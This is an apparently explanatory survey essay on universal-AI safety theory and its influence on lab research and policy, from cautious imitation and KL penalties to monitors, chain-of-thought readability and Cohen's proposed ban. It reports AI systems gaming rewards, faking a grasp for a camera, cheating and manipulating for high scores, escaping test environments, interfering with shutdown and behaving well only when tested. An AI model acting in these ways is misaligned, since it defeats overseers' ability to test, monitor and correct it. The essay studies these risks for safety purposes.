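An agent that only copies a person doesn't need rewards, so it has no reward to tamper with. But a small error can lead it into a situation the person would never have been in, where its training is of little use. Earlier theorems dealt with this by assuming that the environment restarts, which undoes any damage. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops that assumption and lets the imitator keep learning while it acts.

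The imitator keeps a group of leading models of the demonstrator, the person it copies. A model belongs to the group if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the group gives that action. Suppose the group has two models. One gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the other gives them 50% each. The imitator then takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 20% of the time.

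If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, 𝒜 the set of actions and w the starting weight of the true model of the demonstrator, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The true model also stays in the leading group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. If there are two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, that probability is at least 90%, and the bound on the sum is 960,000. That bound would allow the imitator to ask with a probability of 10% on each of 960 million steps.

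The imitator asked the demonstrator far less often in a small simulation. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. That is about 4% of the recommendations, since on most steps nobody wanted a restaurant. This was an easy case because the imitator's starting models included the true one and all had the same simple form.

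Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, as long as the true model stays in the leading group and the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The bound is very loose. With the same two actions and just 100 steps, it gives a guarantee only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^(−920).

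A simpler argument gives a better guarantee over short periods. While the true model is in the group, the total probability of an action at any step is at most twice its probability under the demonstrator, even counting the times when the imitator asks. Over 100 steps, a bad event is therefore at most 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely as under the demonstrator. With these numbers, the theorem gives the better guarantee only after about three million steps.

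The larger assumption is that the models include the true demonstrator. A realistic list of programs is unlikely to contain one that matches a person exactly, and Cohen and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work. They also have no general method for choosing α, which should be well below the unknown weight w.

A faithful imitation of a person could be dangerous too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that an AI that only imitates people could still surpass them by running many copies of itself that share information very quickly. Ordinary human faults, or an ordinary wish to survive, would matter much more in such a system. Guaranteeing that the imitator will behave like its demonstrator isn't enough if the demonstrator would misuse that kind of power.

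### When staying close to a human model fails

Language-model developers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. A base model first learns to predict human text, and further training then rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from the base. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the standard objective, which applies whether the reward r comes from people's preferences or from automatic checks of answers:

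$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the base model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's behaviour, of the logarithm of how many times more likely that behaviour is under the new policy than under the base model. If the base model would do something in one conversation out of 22,000, doing it every time adds ln 22,000, or about 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the divergence. The ideal solution multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward. An answer with a base probability of 1 in 22,000 becomes about as likely as all the others together if its reward is 10λ higher than theirs. Practical training methods only approximate this solution.

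The penalty would be a strong safeguard if the base were a trusted person, because anything the person would never do would carry an infinite penalty. But *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a prediction of the person can be a poor substitute. Suppose a person never deletes the company's files, but a cautious predictor gives deletion a 1% chance. The predictor is only 0.01 nats from the person by the usual measure. An agent that copies the predictor exactly receives no penalty, yet it deletes the files 1% of the time, so its divergence from the person is infinite.

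Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that uses Solomonoff's universal prior. Take any program that models the person, and any event E that hasn't happened yet. Another program behaves in exactly the same way until E and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Both programs have fitted the evidence equally well. The second is longer by at most

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d$$

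bits, where K(U) and K(E) are the complexities of the reward rule and the event. The number vξ is the target reward v multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The predictor therefore has to keep at least a share 2^(−Δ) of its belief on programs that switch. Once E happens, an agent can follow the switched policy for the rest of its life at a total cost of about Δ bits. If Δ were 30, the cost would be about 21 nats, even if no person would ever behave that way.

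Better training data helps little, because it can rule out only a switch at an event that has already happened. The agent can still wait for a simple new event. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

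The term with vξ makes the theorem harder to apply, because that number depends on the whole history and could be complicated. The proof allows some freedom to choose a simpler v, though this may mean less reward. The result also concerns a predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real model.

They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to play both a teacher and a student. They then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. In each conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text), they capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats.

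With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward program scored each empty reply as a neutral 0.5. Because the turns were short, there was room for many such replies. The teacher used most of its allowance at the start, since the base model predicted that the silence would continue once it was established. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it judged the original teacher better than the 20-nat version 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat version 85% of the time.

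Silence didn't become less frequent when the conversations were longer but the limit stayed the same, and with a limit of 20 nats it became more frequent. The total divergence is therefore more informative than the average per token, which falls as a conversation gets longer even if the teacher's behaviour gets worse.

The experiment supports the idea that a learner can, with little penalty, steer a predictor into a simple pattern that people would hardly ever follow. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, which concerns policies that are simple because they maximise reward, whereas silence is simple whether or not it does so. The experiment was also small, with seven training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

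To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the cautious imitator from 2021. They sum up the change as going from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the leading models of a person give some action probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0, an ordinary average gives it a positive probability, but the cautious imitator gives it 0, which makes the penalty for taking it infinite. As long as the true model of the person is among the leading models, any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the person.

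The agent would sometimes have to ask for help, and staying close to human behaviour would limit how far it could surpass people. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator for a large language model. Training several models and using the lowest probability among them might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could fail to account for the same thing.

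### A predictor that checks an agent's actions

The same caution could help a system that only judges whether other agents' actions are dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a system with several theories of the world, one of which is correct. Following the majority could miss a danger that only the correct theory predicts. Relying on the most pessimistic theory would avoid this, but one implausible theory could then block every action. The paper therefore proposes multiplying the harm that each theory predicts by the theory's probability, and using the prediction of the theory with the largest product.

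Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they give an action a 0.1%, 50% and 90% chance of causing harm, respectively. Multiplying each theory's probability by its chance of harm gives 0.0009, 0.045 and 0.009. The second product is the largest, so the system uses the second theory and puts the risk at 50%. If the designers allow risks up to 10%, the system blocks the action, whereas a system that used the average risk of about 5.5% would permit it.

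The proof is short when the data are independent samples from a fixed source. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable. Any theory with a larger product is then less probable than the true theory, so it must predict at least as much harm. From that point on, the system's figure is never too low, but the theorem doesn't determine how much data this takes. In the example, if the third theory were true, the real risk would be 90% and the system would still report 50%.

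Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for data that isn't independent, which is closer to an agent's situation. All the results require the true theory to start with a probability above zero. Somebody also has to provide data about what counts as harm, and an agent might tamper with that data so that the system records no harm when harm has occurred.

Bengio, Cohen and others turned this idea into a broader research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for scientific research, designing safer AI, or as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they happen. The researchers call the system "safe by design", but argue for this without equations.

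Part of the argument is that the training objective has a single correct answer, the right probability given the evidence, so more computing power should bring the system closer to it. More computing power may just help a reward-maximiser find better ways to tamper with its reward. The argument holds only if training approaches the correct answer and the system doesn't develop goals of its own during training.

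Like BoMAI, an AI that only answers questions could still manipulate people through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) examines this risk for a system whose goal is to escape, a goal the Scientist AI is meant not to have. But a system without that goal can still influence events through its predictions. A published election forecast, for example, may change how people vote. The Scientist AI plan therefore has the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes any reason to choose a forecast for its effects, but the forecast may then be wrong about the real world, where people read it.

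One remedy in the 2017 paper is to let the system choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. A guardrail that can only allow or block an action is similarly limited, so it has little opportunity to persuade anyone. But if the agent it checks is a strong optimiser, searching widely for allowed actions that advance its goal, the agent will tend to find actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates, much as the silent teacher found behaviour that its base model had failed to rule out.

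## What did these researchers take into AI companies and policy?

Leike moved from studying ideal agents to studying trainable ones soon after his doctorate. He and Hutter had shown in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable environments are considered, so Pareto optimality, which Hutter had proved for AIXI, doesn't distinguish it from an agent that does nothing. At DeepMind, Leike began working on the question of who supplies the reward, which AIXI's definition leaves open.

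### Learning the reward from people

In practice, somebody has to write a program that calculates the reward or else score everything the agent does. In 2017 Leike, Legg, Christiano, Dario Amodei and two colleagues published an alternative. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the network's scores. If the clips A and B have total scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

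$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B give a predicted 73% chance that the person picks A. If the person picks B, training lowers A's score relative to B's. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

Reward modelling makes a task easier to specify, but the agent can still game the judgement. Another simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

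In 2018 Leike, Everitt, Legg and others proposed extending the method to tasks that people can't easily judge. They assumed that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Where it isn't, people would first train agents to help them judge. Someone assessing a new computer chip, for example, could have one agent estimate its heat output and another look for security flaws. This paper has a documented link to universal AI, because it discusses reward tampering and draws on Everitt's work with Hutter. The link is only plausible for the 2017 method, since Christiano was its lead author and comparing clips makes sense without any knowledge of AIXI.

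The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and ChatGPT depended on it. In lectures in November 2026, Christiano argued that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, much as DeepMind's block-pushing agent learned to evade its tampering detector. If Christiano is right about what the models want, Cohen's argument about reward applies to them far better than Turner's objection suggests. But a model that had only learned a habit of cheating on tests would often behave the same way.

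### Handing alignment research to AI

Leike joined OpenAI in 2021. He planned to build an AI just good and trustworthy enough to speed up research on aligning its successors, which means making them pursue what their developers intend. In March 2022 he called this a "minimal viable product" for alignment, according to *Lessons from Jan Leike*, a collection of quotations. That December, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) defended a programme that combined RLHF, AI help for human evaluators and automated alignment research.

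In July 2023 OpenAI put Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarises the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and using it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike resigned in May 2024 over how much priority OpenAI gave safety (Longterm Wiki, *Jan Leike*). He then joined Anthropic, where he leads work on alignment.

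Leike became more optimistic there. In January 2026, he argued in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. Researchers could check such a model's work because it would be in their own field. By then Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts the team checks for misbehaviour.

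Leike's main evidence that Anthropic could align such a model came from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Each of Anthropic's main releases in 2025 from May onwards did better than the last. But he considered "hard fuzzy tasks" unsolved. These tasks have no clear measure of success, and they include much of alignment research. He suggested separating out the parts that people can measure. In April he explained on X that his team had set automated researchers to work on supervising AI with weak human feedback, because progress there would let them take on fuzzier problems.

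*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment on alignment failures that can be measured. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time, such as deception or flattery, for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly devised a training method, applied it to a small language model for about half an hour and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. (Raising a model from 60% to 90% closes three quarters of the gap.) For all ten faults, the method with the highest score also improved results on a test that the agents never saw.

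Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea for every fault, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. The experiment covers only faults that people already know how to measure, so it provides good evidence for the easier half of Leike's plan but little evidence about fuzzy tasks.

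Jacob Pfau, who repeated his reply to Leike under *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, worries that automated researchers will all make the same mistakes. If ten independent scientists each have a 20% chance of missing an error, the chance that they all miss it is about one in ten million, but for ten copies of one model with the same blind spot, it is still 20%. Pfau also thinks that every part of research, including choosing what to plot, requires fuzzy judgement, so people can't check that judgement separately. The blogger Scott Alexander, in remarks reproduced on Scene Wiki's *Jan Leike*, calls the plan "the best hope" but says it needs a "golden middle", where an AI is simple enough to align fully and intelligent enough to help with superintelligence.

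Later events in 2026 make Leike's January evidence look weaker. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to do well on alignment tests. Leike had looked for a related problem, models behaving better because they recognise a test, and thought it explained only a small part of the improvement.

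### DeepMind's plan

Legg's approach at DeepMind is less dependent on one idea. In April 2025 he and many colleagues published a technical safety plan, which Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, introduced to the public. It divides the risks of severe harm into four classes:

- *Misuse.* A person uses an AI to do harm that its developer wants to prevent.
- *Misalignment.* An AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
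- *Mistakes.* An AI causes harm without realising it.
- *Structural risks.* Harm comes from the way many people and AIs interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. An agent that disabled its operators to protect its reward would be misaligned, but one that poisoned a patient because it misread the evidence would have made a mistake.

The first line of defence against misalignment is to train the model well, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge what another AI has done. This continues the 2018 idea of helper agents, and Legg is an author of both papers. The second line of defence limits the damage if training fails, for example by monitoring the model and restricting what it can access. If training and the safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, both will fail 1% of the time.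 The failures may not be independent, since a model that can fool people during training may also be able to fool a monitor.

The plan also assumes approximate continuity, meaning that AI won't make large, sudden jumps in ability while computing power and research effort grow smoothly. Developers could then test safeguards on one generation of models and improve them for the next. But smooth progress could still leave developers little time. In the version of Solomonoff's law in which the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, progress is smooth, but the tenth doubling takes less than a day and a half.

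In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend the plan as the best account of their team's overall vision, though their priorities have changed. The team used to prefer conceptual methods that might work for superintelligence. It now works closely with the developers of Gemini, because current models may be similar to the ones that automate AI research. The team's methods include MONA, the short-sighted training method that resembles BoMAI.

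The plan doesn't rely on the argument that a powerful agent will seize its reward. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he knows of no particularly compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He works on the problem because he thinks it is plausible enough. Legg's name on the plan shows a personal connection to the universal AI school, but the plan draws more on experience with language models than on AIXI.

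### Keeping the reasoning readable

Monitoring is much easier when a model writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, in ordinary language before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a large group that included Legg, Krakovna and Bengio, called this a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Such text often leaves out the real reasons for an answer, but Shah and Farquhar reply that this happens mostly on easy tasks. They argue that a model needs its written steps for a hard task, including a complicated plot, just as a person who can multiply 7 by 8 silently needs paper to multiply two 20-digit numbers. They accept that their argument shows only that the information is in the text, and that people may still not understand it.

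In September 2026 Shah and Anca Dragan argued publicly for preserving this access in "The case for reasoning transparency", one of the first essays from the DeepMind Institute, where Legg is managing editor. They criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for what they saw as a worrying fall in transparency, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. Mint's *Caution* explains that Astra reportedly uses "recurrent depth", which passes information through the same layers of the network several times. With five passes, a 100-layer network can do 500 steps of computation in a row before it has to write anything. OpenAI itself said it was less able to monitor Astra than the previous model.

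Shah and Dragan think that developers can keep building more capable models if they design them to stay readable, but that competition weakens the incentive to do so. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate sobre la inteligencia* reports two possible rules from their essay. Regulators could cap "opaque serial depth", the amount of step-by-step computation a model can do without leaving readable text, or require developers to show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor.

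The essay comes from employees of a competitor, although Constantin notes that the institute's essays don't represent Google's official view. OpenAI's own researchers later gave the essay some support, finding that the decline between GPT-5 and Astra came partly from choices about architecture, training and cost, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI had also found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which companies may not want to spend on transparency. The researchers also cautioned that a model's ability to alter its written reasoning doesn't prove an intention to deceive, and that models with more of this ability weren't always better at evading monitors.

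### From incentives to agency

Of these researchers' work, Everitt's has been continued most clearly at DeepMind. His influence diagrams show what an agent has an incentive to do, but only once someone has specified what the agent is, what it wants and what it believes. He and colleagues on DeepMind's causal research have since studied how much of this an observer can find out by experiment. Shah and Farquhar describe one result, a proof that a generally competent agent must have learned a world-model, which observers can recover from its behaviour without assuming that it is highly rational. Suppose an agent can choose between trying to make a faulty door open more than k times in 100 attempts and trying to make it open k times or fewer. If it switches from the first goal to the second as k rises past about 70, it evidently expects the door to open about 70% of the time. The group is also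 developing ways to measure how strongly language models pursue goals. This may eventually help determine whether a trained system wants reward, which a diagram of its training can't show.

### A proposed ban

Cohen drew a more drastic conclusion from the theory. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a three-page article published in *Science* that April, proposed forbidding developers to build some agents. Cohen and Kolt wrote it with the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Bengio.

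The ban would apply to sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which are systems designed to prefer the plans they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. The definition includes agents that use reinforcement learning to maximise long-term reward, and systems that imitate such agents. It excludes systems that only imitate people, even though people make long-term plans. The ban is based on Cohen's earlier argument that such an agent would try to stop humans from interfering with its reward.

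Cohen and colleagues think testing can't show that a highly capable agent of this kind is safe. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control is itself dangerous, but if the opportunity is fake, the agent may notice and behave well until it has a real one. An agent that recognised 99% of tests and misbehaved only in the rest would have a 37% chance of passing 100 independent tests.

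They therefore propose that governments intervene before anyone builds the agent. Regulators would list dangerous capabilities and cautiously estimate the resources needed to build a long-term planner that had them. Developers would have to report these resources, including powerful models they could turn into planners, and governments would strictly control how the resources were used.

Tests in 2026 did expose dangerous behaviour, most notably when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but this doesn't show that passing those tests would have proved safety. The Hugging Face test also harmed an outside company because the agents could get out of the test environment. DeepMind's team has tried to make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real use. Shah and Farquhar still doubt that these tests would catch a very competent schemer, which is close to what Cohen and colleagues claim.

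The definition is a bigger problem. Modern language models learn from both human text and rewards, so they are partly imitators and partly planners. Cohen and colleagues don't say exactly where short planning ends and long planning begins, and companies have strong commercial reasons to want agents that can work alone for days. Limits on computing power also go out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit set in 2024 would by 2026 allow systems that would have needed nine times as much computing power in 2024. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) cites the proposed ban but argues for regulating agents by how autonomously they operate. Anyone who shares Shah's doubts that AI will be misaligned by default will also find it hard to justify banning a whole class of agents.

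Hassabis suggested a very different policy in another of the DeepMind Institute's first essays. According to Cadena 3, he wants a standards body led by the United States to test the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first, and the body would eventually keep its tests secret so that companies couldn't prepare models for them. But secrecy doesn't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, which is the difficulty Cohen and colleagues had raised.

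No country is known to have adopted the ban by late 2026. The European Union's AI Act prohibits particular uses of AI, such as social scoring, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither outlaws long-term planning agents as a class. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in the autumn. Nathan Calvin, whose objections Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it would make it extremely hard for the American government to block the development of an AI system. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders went further than Cohen and colleagues by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

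## Do theorems about uncomputable agents apply to real systems?

Cohen's proposed ban is meant for machines that people might build, but it rests on an argument about uncomputable agents. The most serious doubts about the theory behind such arguments come from Hutter and his students, who showed that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on a choice its definition leaves open, and that AIXI cannot model itself as part of the world.

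### A prior that makes AIXI fear hell

The universal prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, but the length of a program depends on the universal computer that runs it. This hardly matters for prediction, because switching computers changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such guarantee holds for AIXI.

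Take any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, and call it π. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Now define a hell environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter combine the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is a small positive number. The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. As long as the agent follows π, both parts make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the hell environment's share from 1/(1 + ε).

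If ε is 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. Even if deviating earned the maximum reward in the remaining 1% of cases, its expected value would be less than 0.01. So if AIXI expects an average reward of 0.02 from doing nothing, it does nothing, even when another action would bring 1, and it never learns that hell doesn't exist. Another of their priors makes AIXI indifferent between all actions for its whole finite lifetime, and Leike's thesis adds one that stops AIXItl, the computable variant, from acting at all.

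Leike and Hutter agree that such priors are unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural one. One proposal is to accept only universal computers that can run an ordinary computer's programs with few extra bits. The hell prior would pass this test, since it needs only 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. The test also doesn't specify which computer counts as ordinary.

A similar construction undermines universal intelligence, Υ. If 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a suitable computer, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent only relative to a chosen computer, and Hutter's early claim that it is "universally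 optimal" fails. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that you wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because a system that starts out knowing about roads would do better on Earth.

The result also weakens claims about danger. Cohen's argument that an advanced agent will test whether it can control its reward assumes that the agent has no strong initial bias against the idea, and the hell prior shows how strong a bias can be. In principle, designers could use the hell prior for safety by making π the behaviour they want, but they would first have to write π as a program, which they could then run directly.

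Cohen's agents with mentors are less vulnerable to a bad prior, because a mentor tries things that the agent wouldn't. The performance theorems for these agents hold for any prior that gives the truth some weight, though a bad prior can delay the benefit enormously. BoMAI's safety proof depends on the prior much more directly.

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent called BayesExp explores enough to overcome any universal prior in the long run, but to do so it must take actions that it believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Designers who want to correct AIXI's false beliefs about danger therefore face the problem that Cohen, Catt and Hutter later proved for strongly asymptotically optimal agents, which also try actions that they correctly believe are dangerous.

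### An agent outside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. AIXI's world-models are all computable, but AIXI isn't, so none of them can contain it. Its planning formula also assumes that AIXI will still be there at every later step to choose the best action.

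Suppose a robot run by AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 in each of the next ten cycles, and can earn an extra 1 by selling a chip that its computer needs to run. AIXI may assign a value of 6 to selling the chip and 5 to keeping it, because nothing in its formula connects the chip with its ability to choose. Selling would bring only 1, because the computer would then stop.

A world-model can partly make up for this by predicting that rewards stop when the chip is removed. AIXI might learn this by watching other computers break. It can't safely learn this from its own experience, because the decisive evidence arrives only when the agent no longer works.

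The obvious fix is an agent that uses the universal prior to predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and study it in a very simple environment, where the reward always equals the action just taken, 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliable. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.

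The difference comes from how the two weigh hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis predicts every reward correctly but treats the actions as coin flips, while another predicts 90% of the actions and 80% of the rewards. Joint AIXI multiplies these figures and gets 0.5 for the first and 0.72 for the second, so it comes to favour the hypothesis that is worse at predicting rewards. Ordinary AIXI counts only the rewards and favours the first. (The universal prior also includes hypotheses that are good at both, so a lasting failure requires a sequence of actions that no computer could generate.)

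This failure is narrower than the one with the chip. The proof uses actions picked to defeat the predictor, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem in every deterministic environment, though perhaps not in random ones. None of their theorems is about an agent that gets damaged or reprogrammed.

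AIXI's difficulty representing itself affects some safety arguments more than others. A camera that delivers the reward is part of the environment, so AIXI can represent tampering with it. Its own shutdown and retraining are harder to represent. That is no reason to expect real systems to overlook them, since language models have read about both, and some have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests.

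### Do real systems approach AIXI?

The usual reply to these objections is that AIXI describes a limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Wyeth, among others, defends a version of this reply. It calls AIXI the endpoint of a continuum and says that increasingly powerful systems can approximate it from below. The report compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't contain the plans for a modern engine. It also accepts that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI and that the choice of universal computer may matter in practice.

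For conclusions about AIXI's safety to apply to real systems, those systems would have to behave increasingly like AIXI, and approaching its score doesn't guarantee that. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable agent can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table, whatever it does afterward. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, 44 stored steps are enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score.

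A more realistic design combines a planner with a learned predictor that is almost as good as the ideal one on its training data. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, points out that the planner's choices then determine where the predictor's errors matter. In one of his examples, an agent takes a series of actions, each 0 or 1. The all-zeros series has a 25% chance of a reward, but the predictor puts it at 75%. Every other series has a 50% chance, which it predicts correctly. With 20 actions, random training tries the all-zeros series about once in a million episodes, so the predictor's average error is less than a millionth of a bit per episode. The planner still picks that series, because it has the highest predicted chance of a reward.

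Suwandi also proves that in infinitely many computable environments the extra prediction error can be of the order of

$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

where η is the average error in training, in bits per episode, and K(μ) is the complexity of the true environment. The factor κ is the largest ratio between how often the agent reaches a situation in use and how often training reached it. With an η of 0.001, a κ of 10 and an environment of only 20 bits, this comes to about 10,000, which makes the guarantee worthless.

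This is a worst case, and Suwandi also has a reassuring result. Suppose the agent has only a 1% chance of entering situations that it reaches more than ten times as often as training did. With the same η, the predictor's estimate of the agent's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then off by at most about 0.07. So the reply about limits can work for an agent that stays near familiar situations. It is least convincing for the agents that worry Cohen most, those that pursue unprecedented plans.

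Suwandi applies his analysis to Golden Handcuffs, a pessimistic agent by Ebtekar and Cohen that hands control to a mentor when its prospects look bad. With a large enough margin, an approximate version will ask for help whenever the ideal one would. But in another of his examples, neither version asks, and in one of two equally likely worlds the ideal agent always succeeds while the approximate one always fails. The ideal agent is exactly indifferent between two actions, so even a tiny approximation error can change which one is chosen. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations of their agent will stay cautious, but showing this requires a separate proof of what the agent does when it doesn't ask for help.

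### Missing probability as ignorance

Two papers from late 2025 change the ideal agent. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI pursue any utility function that scores whole histories, as long as the distant future makes little enough difference to the score. They prove that a best policy then exists. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t at time t, always does better by waiting one more step.

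They also reconsider the probability that goes missing when a world-model stops making predictions. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had interpreted it as the chance that the agent dies, but it could instead represent ignorance about what comes next. Under this interpretation, the agent considers every way of assigning the missing probability and values its plan by the worst one.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. Otherwise they can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one has a 50% chance of giving 2 and a 50% chance of ending the interaction. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth only 2/3 if the end means death, with a reward of 0 from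 then on. An agent that assumes the worst continuation instead expects the lowest possible reward, 1, after the end, so it values always taking the risk at 4/3 and chooses the risky action.

With rewards between −1 and 0, an agent that interprets missing probability as death seeks it, as Martin and colleagues showed. An agent that interprets it as ignorance assumes a reward of −1 forever and avoids it, so Martin and colleagues' tripwire of negative rewards would fail. The choice of interpretation therefore changes a safety conclusion, although that conclusion was already shaky. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

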